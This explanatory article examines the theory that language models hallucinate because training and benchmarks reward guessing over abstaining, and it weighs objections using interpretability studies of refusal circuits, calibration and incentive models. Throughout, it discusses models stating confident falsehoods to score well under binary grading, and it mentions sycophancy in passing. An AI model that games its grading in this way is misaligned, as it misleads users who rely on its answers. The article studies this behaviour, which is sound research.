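# Objections to explaining hallucination as a learned guessing strategy

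## The claim that models hallucinate because guessing pays

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting, one piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Their mistakes tend to be fluent and specific, so a reader cannot tell an invented birthday or court case from a real one just by looking at it. In May 2025, a group of researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model with openly available weights, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

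Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a prominent explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), restates the theory and adds an experiment on four commercial models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. They compare a language model to a student who leaves no exam question blank, since a blank scores nothing and a guess might score a mark. But a student chooses to bluff and knows it, and it is far from obvious that either is true of a language model. Some false statements, such as a slip in the middle of a long calculation, may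 also have little to do with guessing.

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In pretraining, they fit a model to an enormous body of text so that it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One aim of post-training is to reduce hallucination, for instance by getting the model to abstain, which means saying something like "I don't know" instead of answering.

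Calibration is the agreement between confidence and results over many cases. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy, because a forecaster can meet it with useless forecasts, such as giving the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

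The argument about pretraining assumes that every statement in the training text is true. Real training text contains many falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to make real models do worse. They make the assumption because they want to prove that fitting a model to text produces false statements even when the text contains none.

To get there they compare generating a statement with the apparently easier job of judging one. Call the set of plausible valid statements V and the set of plausible false ones E. For birthdays E is far larger than V, with 364 wrong dates to every right one. Now set up a test that draws half its statements from the training distribution and half at random from E, and asks of each: is this valid? Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than 1/|E|,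 and as false otherwise. The error rate of the same model when it generates text then obeys a bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a weak kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's output falls among the statements to which it assigns high probability and how often the training text does.

The proof considers the two ways such a judge can go wrong. It can accept a false statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The model then generates the statement more than 1/|E| of the time, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which explains the factor of two. The judge can also reject a true statement because the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. Suppose such statements make up a fifth of the training distribution. If the model is calibrated, about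 a fifth of its output will also be statements at or below that threshold. True statements can account for very little of that fifth, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it is false.

Much of the argument depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the real text. If a model put too little total probability on its high-rated statements, raising all their probabilities slightly in proportion would lower the loss. A model at a minimum therefore has no such gap, provided it is flexible enough to make that adjustment. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match grew worse after reinforcement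 learning.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that never hallucinates is easy to describe, and Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check several against the bound in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT. One of these models replies "I don't know" to everything, so its error rate is zero. When used to classify statements as valid or invalid, it rejects almost every valid one, so twice its misclassification rate is about 1. But δ is also close to 1, because the model's only output is a sentence that makes up little of the training text, and the bound drops to about zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. An assistant that abstains whenever it should would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, and rightly so, although the confidence it states in words could still match how often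 it is right.

The bound bites hardest where no pattern separates true from false. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn. Birthdays do not, and for arbitrary facts of this kind the authors derive a floor from what they call the singleton rate: the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Their illustration is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. (Strictly, the denominator counts every mention, so a film star's birthday weighs as often as it appears.)

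The errors that the theorem counts are on facts the training text never mentions, not on those it mentions once, which a model could memorise. Facts mentioned once, called singletons, are used to estimate how many unmentioned facts there are, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species, she should expect about one in five of her next catches to belong to a species she has not yet seen. Likewise, if a fifth of the mentions of birthdays are singletons, about a fifth of further mentions will concern people who are new to the model. The training text has no information about these people's birthdays, and the proof treats each date as if it were picked at random after training had ended. A calibrated model still names dates about as often as the training text does, and for these people it will name the wrong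 one 364 times in 365.

The full theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate: 2/364 for birthdays, a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and δ. With a billion examples, the first two corrections are about half a percentage point each, so the 20% becomes roughly 19% for a well calibrated model. The paper also describes a calibrated learning procedure whose error rate hardly exceeds the singleton rate, so the lower bound can't be raised by much.

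Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this result, though without prompts or the option of abstaining. The result has some empirical support. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate). They also deliberately made their models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the corpus, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. That fits a theorem in which calibration forces the errors. However, simulations are well suited to a theorem about arbitrary facts, and they leave open how high the singleton rate is for the questions people actually ask chatbots.

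Arbitrary facts are also just one source of misclassification, and Kalai and colleagues list several more:

- Poor models. An old-fashioned program that predicts each word from the two before it cannot know whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", and will get at least half of such cases wrong. The authors put mistakes in counting letters under this heading, and in the *Nature* article fabricated references too.
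- Shifted prompts. Users ask things that differ from anything common in the training text, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.
- Hard computation. No model can decrypt a message in a secure code without the key, however much text it has seen.
- False training data. A base model may repeat the errors and conspiracy theories that it was fed.

The theorem connects these varied causes to errors in generation, but only the arbitrary facts come with a rate that one could in principle estimate by counting in the training text. None of the causes involves an exam-taker's incentive to bluff, so if the guessing explanation ended here, the word "guessing" would be little more than a figure of speech. A base model names a wrong date because it imitates text in which people name dates.

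### Why a guess outscores a blank

Developers have post-training methods that help remove the errors pretraining leaves, yet models still state falsehoods confidently. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how the field grades models. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, use binary grading, like an exam that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention.

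Under this rule, abstaining is never the best response. An abstention always scores 0, but at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1, however small, so its expected score is above 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that guesses 10 September as a stranger's birthday. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which gives it a higher expected score than abstaining. The same is true for a model with a search engine whenever the search finds nothing.

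Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from the leaderboards they considered most influential in June 2025 and found that nine use binary grading. These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The exception is WildBench, where another language model marks replies to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its marking instructions, a reply that fails to help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may well score lower than a hallucination. The sample is small and covers only one point in time. Kalai and colleagues note in the *Nature* article that by 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had reported a net score that subtracts a point for every error.

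OpenAI's published results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how the scoring rule affects rankings. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy, the older model ranks higher by two points, even though it makes nearly three times as many errors. If each error instead subtracts one point, the newer model ranks higher, with −4 points per hundred questions compared with −51 for o4-mini.

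"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question itself. It proposes doing this in the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests for hallucination will have little influence beside them. Each question would give a confidence target t, the probability of being right above which the model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t/(1−t) points. This penalty puts the break-even point at t: an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller.

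Abstaining always scores 0. Under binary grading, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so the model should give it. At a target of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the same answer earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model should abstain. (The preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2; the *Nature* article has 3.) The expected scores at several levels of confidence are as follows:

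| Chance of being right | Binary grading | Target 0.5 (penalty 1) | Target 0.75 (penalty 3) | Target 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want the target stated openly because no single penalty suits every use. They contrast a wrong guess at an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong figure for the load an elevator can carry. If the penalty is hidden, a model cannot adapt to it, so a cautious model will do better under some scoring rules and a bold one under others. If the target is stated, one model can do well under all of them by guessing when the instructions favour it and abstaining when they do not, an ability they call behavioural calibration. They concede one argument for hidden rules, which is that real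 users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be.

### Two claims of different strength

The argument so far concerns what a good test-taker should do. It does not follow that language models do it, or that they do it for this reason. The authors' wording shifts between two claims. The training claim is that training rewards models that answer when they should decline, regardless of their internal processes. The decision claim is that a model registers its own uncertainty and answers anyway because answering is rewarded. Most objections to the guessing explanation are to the decision claim.

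The training claim can be true even if the model has no internal uncertainty. Suppose there are two versions of a model, each right about half the time when it answers. One answers every question, while the other declines one question in five, regardless of which answers are likely to be wrong. Under binary grading they score about 0.5 and 0.4. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version will keep the one that never abstains, even though neither version uses an estimate of its confidence.

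Several statements of the claim require only a weaker reading, in which the incentive acts first on people and companies, and on models only through what those people build and select. Kalai and colleagues write of benchmarks with binary grading that "optimizing models for these benchmarks may therefore foster hallucinations", which describes the effect of a procedure. In the *Nature* article they add that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", by which they mean the choice of data, architectures and algorithms as well as training itself. OpenAI is more careful still, writing that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations" but that they motivate developers to build models that guess.

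Other passages go further and, read literally, attribute a decision to the model. The clearest case is the analogy with students. Kalai and colleagues describe students who bluff on written exams, "submitting plausible answers in which they have little confidence", and say that language models face similar tests. To bluff in this sense, a student must have an answer, doubt it, and submit it anyway. The *Nature* article calls guessing "a dominant strategy", a term from game theory for an option that a player should prefer whatever the circumstances, and OpenAI writes of "strategically guessing when uncertain". Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asks why a model would ever say "I don't know" when it can guess and have a chance of being right.

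It would be unfair to hold Kalai and colleagues to every metaphor, since their formal work is more guarded. Their theorem about binary grading shows what would be optimal for a test-taker who has beliefs about the right answer, knows that abstaining earns nothing, and wants the highest expected score. Whether a language model resembles such a test-taker is an empirical question that the theorem does not address, and Vempala himself calls the work "entirely theoretical". The most telling remark comes in the discussion of confidence targets, where Kalai and colleagues say that existing models "may or may not exhibit behavioral calibration". If a model's abstentions did not follow its chances of being right, it could hardly be weighing those chances against the payoff. By allowing for that possibility, they in effect leave open whether models decide to guess by weighing the payoff.

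The distinction matters for the remedy as well as the theory. At a target of 0.75, the earlier model that is right half of the time earns −1 point per question if it answers everything, and −0.8 if it declines a fifth of the questions at random. If the model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, the best it can do is decline them all, for a score of 0. An error penalty would then teach it to stop answering rather than to be honest about when it is unsure. The proposal doesn't require today's models to weigh their doubts, since new scoring might teach them to, but it does require them to have some doubt for the training to work with.

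The decision claim requires two things of a model, besides developers who like high scores. First, the model must be able to abstain when it begins its reply, and something inside it must choose between abstaining and answering. A habit of producing whatever kind of text the question calls for would not be enough. Second, the model must have an internal measure of uncertainty that tends to be higher when the answer is wrong and that can influence whether it answers. Kalai and colleagues cite research that finds signals in models' activations that predict errors, but a signal that is predictive on average may still miss many errors, and it may have no influence on what the model writes.

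The guessing explanation also requires that training taught the model to answer despite its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning under binary grading could teach this, at least where abstentions occur in training and earn less reward than lucky guesses. Comparing finished models and releasing the top scorer has a much less targeted effect, since it can raise the number of answers without changing how the model's uncertainty affects whether it declines.

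## Whether a model decides to answer or decline

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that a language model, unlike a student who bluffs on an exam, has no option to leave a question blank. Their paper, an unreviewed preprint from December 2025, is a direct rebuttal of the guessing explanation. It starts from the design of the transformer, the neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Given a question, it must produce some continuation, so on their view what Kalai and colleagues call guessing is the only thing it can do, and rewards can't make it prefer guessing to an alternative it doesn't have.

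They also attribute the errors to how a transformer learns. It learns which words go together, so its continuations tend to be true where the training text is plentiful. When there is little text on a subject, such as the life of an obscure scholar, the model fills the gap with details that fit the pattern. The network then has only a weak signal about the next word, which does not record that a fact is missing. "I do not know", they write, "has no internal correlate" in a transformer. If so, new scoring rules might change how a model sounds, but they could never get it to decline at the right moments.

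Both sides agree on much of this diagnosis. The theorem about birthdays also traces a base model's errors to facts missing from the training text, and unlike the rebuttal, it gives a rate for them. The dispute is about post-training, where the objection conflates two claims that need separate treatment. The first is that a model can only guess. The second is that a model can decline, but what triggers this is unrelated to what the model knows.

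A model does not have to guess, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. It must produce some token, but that requirement does not determine which one. Of the two OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA, one abstained on about half of the questions and the other on almost none. A single model can also do both, with no change to its architecture or weights. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with pickleball. They then asked it in the usual chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

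Ackermann and Emanuilov partly concede this. They allow that a model can learn to produce abstentions, but only as "just another token sequence" that appears when a prompt resembles those paired with it in training. Abstentions of this kind are enough for the training claim. If training can determine when the sequence appears, then rewards can make it more or less common, whether or not it means anything to the model.

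The remaining objection, about what triggers an abstention, is much better. On this view, the model reacts to cues in the prompt and cannot detect gaps in its own knowledge. This is a claim about the network's internals, so an argument from architecture alone cannot establish it.

### What an outside fact-checker can prove

Ackermann and Emanuilov's own evidence comes from a system outside the network, the Licensing Oracle, which they had tested a month earlier in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). They regard the results as decisive against the guessing explanation.

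The Oracle checks a model's answer before the reader sees it. The model drafts the answer with the help of a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (the Colorado River, traverses, Colorado). Another program extracts the factual claims from the draft in the same three-part form. The Oracle looks up each claim in the graph and checks it against some general rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the system replaces the draft with "I don't know".

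The main test used questions about rivers in the United States. Without outside help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 42.0% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 50.1%. The system with the Oracle answered 89.1% correctly, gave no false answers, and abstained only when appropriate. A smaller test, with 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, gave nearly the same results. But ordinary retrieval without the Oracle reached 89.5%, so the gain in accuracy came from looking things up.

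The Oracle's perfect score for abstention almost follows from the definitions. Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate if the graph does not support the claim, and the Oracle abstains under that same condition. They also assume in the evaluation that the extracting program never misreads a draft. A language model supplied about 15% of the graph's attributes, and they ran each condition only once. A filter like this is useful where a complete and reliable database exists, but its success in stopping errors tells us little about what caused them or whether better training could prevent them.

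In the part of the experiment that does bear on training, the authors fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on data in which they had replaced incorrect answers with "I don't know". Afterwards, 56.7% of the model's abstentions were appropriate, and it abstained in 63.7% of the cases where it should have. If a model abstained at random, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate would match the share of questions that call for abstention. The authors interpret 56.7% as barely better than chance, which assumes that about half of the questions call for abstention. The figure alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the model had learned to recognise its own ignorance.

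More importantly, training a model to imitate examples is different from changing how its answers are scored, and no condition in the experiment changed the penalty for a wrong answer. The Oracle experiments therefore can't support the rebuttal's claim that hallucination persists "even when incentives encourage abstention". If anything, the fine-tuned Gemma is evidence against the rebuttal's central claim, since a modest amount of training got a transformer to say "I don't know" on a large scale.

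### A default refusal and what switches it off

Anthropic's researchers also looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, in work they published in March 2025, to find out why it apologised about Michael Batkin and not about Michael Jordan. Their method breaks up the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with one recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. It then estimates how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others, and in the end how strongly it raises or lowers the next word. For questions about people, the account runs as follows:

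1. The chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks. Declining is therefore the model's default.
2. A name strengthens the default. The network treats names as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise, and its "unfamiliar name" features add to the activity of the "can't answer" group.
3. The word "sport" meanwhile activates features that favour naming a sport. For Michael Batkin the "can't answer" group outweighs them, and the reply opens with an apology.
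4. The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, and these activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. With the default out of the way, the model replies "Basketball".

A diagram like this could show only correlations, so the researchers intervened on the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The interventions changed whether the model answered, even though the questions stayed the same.

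The same circuit may explain how a model comes to give a false answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in deep learning, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined when asked about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers and a less familiar name. Several of the "known answer" features that the researchers had identified were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy. It seems that the familiar name had switched off the refusal although the model lacked the fact, and that the model then produced the most plausible title it could.

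The researchers acknowledge gaps in this account. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, although the diagram implies that it would. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is therefore probably one part of a larger mechanism. The evidence for the circuit comes from a handful of prompts to one model.

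An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), gives it broader support. The researchers asked Gemma 2, an older family of open models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many directions with only a few active at once, to look for directions that separate known entities from unknown ones.

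The researchers found some directions that separate known from unknown entities across all four kinds. One is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", but not on the real names that these distort. Such directions separate known from unknown entities best in the middle layers of the network, well before the model starts its reply. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the directions for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, as expected.

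The steering experiments are more important here because they test whether the directions affect the model's behavior. Gemma 2 declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities without any intervention. When the researchers added the "unknown entity" direction to the activity of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, it declined nearly all of them. When they altered the network so that nothing in it could write to that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known entity" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in at least one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The researchers compared these results with steering along ten random directions. The entity directions had similar but weaker effects in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

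Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline anything, but the same directions control refusals in the chat model. The researchers infer that fine-tuning made use of an existing mechanism. Pretraining produces an internal signal of whether a name is familiar, presumably because this helps to predict text, and post-training then connects that signal to the words "I don't have that information". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ignorance has no internal correlate. It also fits the weaker claim that models learn abstention from examples, since Google's developers included examples of refusal in Gemma 2's training for this purpose.

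### Familiarity and the odds of being right

At least some models therefore have a switch between answering and declining, at least for questions about named things. Under the decision claim, this switch must also depend on the model's uncertainty about its answer. In the experiments on names, it seems to depend more on whether the model recognizes the name.

Recognising a name and being likely to answer correctly usually go together. People write more about famous people, so a model that recognises a name has usually also learned some facts about its bearer. Ferrando and colleagues' labels rely on this link, since they sort entities by how many facts the model gets right and leave out the mixed cases. But a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. Recognising Karpathy's name, for example, did not give Claude 3.5 Haiku access to a list of his papers. A switch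 that tracks recognition gives the same reading for a famous physicist's nationality, which the model has almost certainly learned, and the title of her third paper, which it may not have, whereas a switch that tracked the odds of a correct answer would respond to the particular question.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines Bielik, a family of Polish language models, and finds an internal signal of familiarity that works for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The signal gives similar scores to obscure real people and invented ones. This is not a serious flaw, since a model that knows nothing about a real athlete should decline just as it would for an invented one. However, recognition already works in small models, while knowledge of less famous people requires larger models and more repetition in the training text. A small model can therefore recognize which names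 are familiar but know few facts about them, which makes familiarity a poor guide to whether it should answer.

A model's familiarity signal need not lead it to decline, either. The Bielik models had the signal but hardly ever declined to answer. Under identical prompts Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, consistently declined for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 obscure real ones, but for only 7 of 42 well-known ones. So the prompts allowed abstention, and the models differed in whether familiarity affected what they said. A related study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), found that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar divide across a panel of models asked about people of varying fame. Some often declined, mostly for people few models recognised, while others always supplied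 a confident biography.

The strongest evidence that familiarity is not the whole story comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured each model's leaning before it had written a word. The vocabulary splits into tokens that begin an abstention and all the others, which they count as beginning an answer. Their measure takes the best-scoring token from each group and subtracts one score from the other:

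margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases, so in these models the opening token almost always determines whether the model answers or declines.

The researchers compared margins on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required several steps of reasoning with a supporting document removed. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average, where 50% would be chance. Recognition of names can't explain all of this difference. Still, the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for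 the best model to 41% for the worst.

They then looked for the components of each network that affect the margin, and found that about 5% had a clear effect in the typical model. Components that pushed the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards abstaining tended to act later, as a correction that was often too weak. A small separate classifier, trained on the activity of these components, was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own margin at deciding when to abstain. The components therefore carry information about answerability that is not reflected in the model's first word.

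This sequence differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and a familiar name overrides it. Both accounts could be right, since the models, questions and methods were different. If the result of Nguyen and colleagues holds up, it is the closest result here to the decision claim, because it describes models that answer despite an internal signal that they should abstain. But there are two reasons for caution. First, the fault lies in the question or the supplied text, not in what the model has memorised, so the margin might track answerability well but doubtful memories badly. Second, the researchers did not vary the rewards for answering and abstaining, so they show that the answering signal outweighs the abstention signal, but not that it does so because answering is better rewarded.

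A model could behave as if it were choosing whether to answer without literally making a choice. A stick insect keeps still when a bird lands nearby because keeping still helped its ancestors survive, not because it calculates the odds of being seen. Training could likewise leave a model with a threshold for declining that scores well over a large set of questions, without the model comparing odds and scores when it replies. For a literal choice, the network must internally estimate the chance that this particular answer is right and compare that estimate with the score for abstaining, and the reply must change when either changes enough.

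Penalties for errors distinguish a model that weighs its chance of being right from one with no sense of its own uncertainty, whereas under binary grading both would answer every question. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right about a group of equally familiar names, and the confidence target is 0.75, so each error loses 3 points. Answering every question earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points per question, while declining them all earns 0. A model that has only familiarity to go on should therefore answer.

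But average accuracy can hide large differences between questions. Suppose that three quarters of those questions concern well-known facts, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and the rest concern obscure ones, which it gets right 35% of the time. The model then scores an average of 0.35 − 0.65 × 3 = −1.6 points on each obscure question it answers. A model that could distinguish the two kinds would decline the obscure questions and average 0.6 points per question overall, three times as much as the model that relies on familiarity.

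The evidence from names suggests that the decision claim is at best half right about today's models. They can decline, and something inside them affects whether they do, which is more than Ackermann and Emanuilov allow. But the Karpathy error does not look like a bluff, because a familiar name seems to have kept the signal for doubt from building up. There may also be finer signals. Ferrando and colleagues report some directions that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers, though these need not affect whether the model declines.

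The default refusal would also be odd if training only rewarded guesses, because reinforcement under pure binary grading should wear it away. Anthropic's researchers say that fine-tuning trains the model to avoid guessing when it acts as an assistant, and Google's developers trained Gemma 2 to decline some questions. So post-training both encourages and discourages guessing, and at least for these models the guessing explanation depends on which influence is stronger and how often.

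These findings do not refute the training claim, which does not depend on what controls whether a model declines. If familiarity controls it, rewards can still change how familiar a name must be before the model answers. Binary grading favours a lower threshold, and error penalties can favour a higher one. The differences between models fit this well. Bielik has the signal but hardly declines, while Gemma-4-12B has learned to decline for many unfamiliar names. But this is weak evidence, because the studies examine finished models from different developers, whose training differed in many ways, and none of them trains the same model under two scoring rules.

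### Acting well on a mistaken picture

An intermediate position is that a model responds to rewards in an orderly way, but based on a wrong picture of how they work. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) develops this position with tools from theoretical economics. It describes an agent that acts, observes the results, and adopts whichever of its available world models fits them best. The agent then takes whichever action is best according to that model. If none of its available models is correct, the agent can settle into bad behaviour that its own experience keeps confirming.

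For hallucination, Xu and colleagues consider two possible replies, a truthful one that may admit uncertainty and a false one that is fluent and confident. A reward model, which scores replies during training in place of human judges, approves the truthful reply with probability p_T and the fluent falsehood with probability p_F. These probabilities are separate, so both can be high. The agent, however, can only represent a trade-off between them. It assigns fluent falsehoods some probability θ of approval and truthful replies 1 − θ, so it always treats evidence for one as evidence against the other. Xu and colleagues intend this as a simple model of an agent that mistakes fluency for accuracy.

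If π is the share of its replies that are fluent falsehoods, the value of θ that best fits the agent's experience is

θ = π × p_F + (1 − π) × (1 − p_T)

and the agent prefers the fluent falsehood whenever θ is above 0.5. The condition for hallucination follows from this. Truthfulness is the only behaviour that can last if and only if

p_T > 0.5 > p_F

The reward model must approve truthful replies more than half the time (p_T > 0.5) and fluent falsehoods less than half the time (p_F < 0.5). Otherwise, hallucination can persist, either as a settled habit or as part of a cycle. To be truthful, an agent with a correct picture needs only that the reward model approve truthful replies more often than fluent falsehoods (p_T > p_F), which is a much weaker condition.

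Suppose that the reward model approves 80% of truthful replies and 60% of fluent falsehoods. An agent with a correct picture would tell the truth, since it is approved more often. An agent of the mistaken kind that has only produced fluent falsehoods sees them succeed 60% of the time, so θ is 0.6, and it infers that the truth would succeed only 40% of the time. It keeps hallucinating and never learns that the truth would succeed 80% of the time. If the same agent had started with only truthful replies, it would have θ = 0.2 and would stay truthful. An agent that begins with more than three quarters fluent falsehoods (π > 0.75) stays with them. When the reward model approves both kinds of reply less than half of the time, neither habit is stable. The agent can switch back and forth, because it infers that whichever kind it is not giving would succeed more often.

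This usefully corrects the simplest version of the guessing explanation by showing how hallucination might persist under rewards that already favour honesty, because of what the model learned before the rewards changed. It also keeps part of the student analogy, since the agent pursues approval as well as it can given what it believes. But the agent need not be bluffing, because it is mistaken about what wins approval. The familiar-name error is different, because the network treats recognition as a sign of knowledge and may have no false beliefs about the rewards.

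How far the position applies to real models depends on the assumed trade-off. The threshold of 0.5 follows directly from requiring the agent's two probabilities to add up to 1. An agent that could estimate them separately would not stay stuck if it tried both replies often enough. Xu and colleagues derive the result by relabelling their analysis of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, and call it a conceptual generalisation, not a new theorem. They also count both a correct answer and an honest "I don't know" as truthful replies, although binary grading gives a point only to the correct answer.

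They report that behavioural experiments with six families of models match the predicted pattern. Matching behaviour supports the claim that models act as if they held such a picture. But someone would have to examine a network's internals, as Ferrando and colleagues did for familiarity, to show that it contains anything like θ and that changing θ changes the reply.

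## How well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Even if a model used its own uncertainty when answering, as the decision claim requires, this would help only if the model were more uncertain about its wrong answers than about its right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that the difference is too small for models to eliminate their errors without also withholding many correct answers.

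Critics of this explanation accept that models have a sense of their own uncertainty, but object that it works better for predicting how many answers will be wrong than for identifying which ones. They argue that most of the recent progress on factual questions came from models learning more facts, and little from models getting better at noticing which facts they lack. They conjecture that the ability to notice these gaps may be limited in principle. The argument covers short factual questions with a clear answer, especially on obscure subjects, asked of models without a search engine.

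### Calibration without discrimination

Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide which questions to decline, because that confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

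The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose can only switch such a model from answering everything to answering nothing. At a confidence target of 0.5, each error loses 1 point, so the model scores 60 − 40 = 20 points by answering all 100 questions. At a target of 0.75, each error loses 3 points. Answering everything would then score 60 − 120 = −60 points, so the model should decline every question and score 0. A model with the same 60 right answers that could recognise its 40 errors would score 60 under either target.

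Calibration is also much easier to repair. Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, and 40% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. A developer can calibrate the model by relabeling the two levels as 70% and 40%. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, so the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

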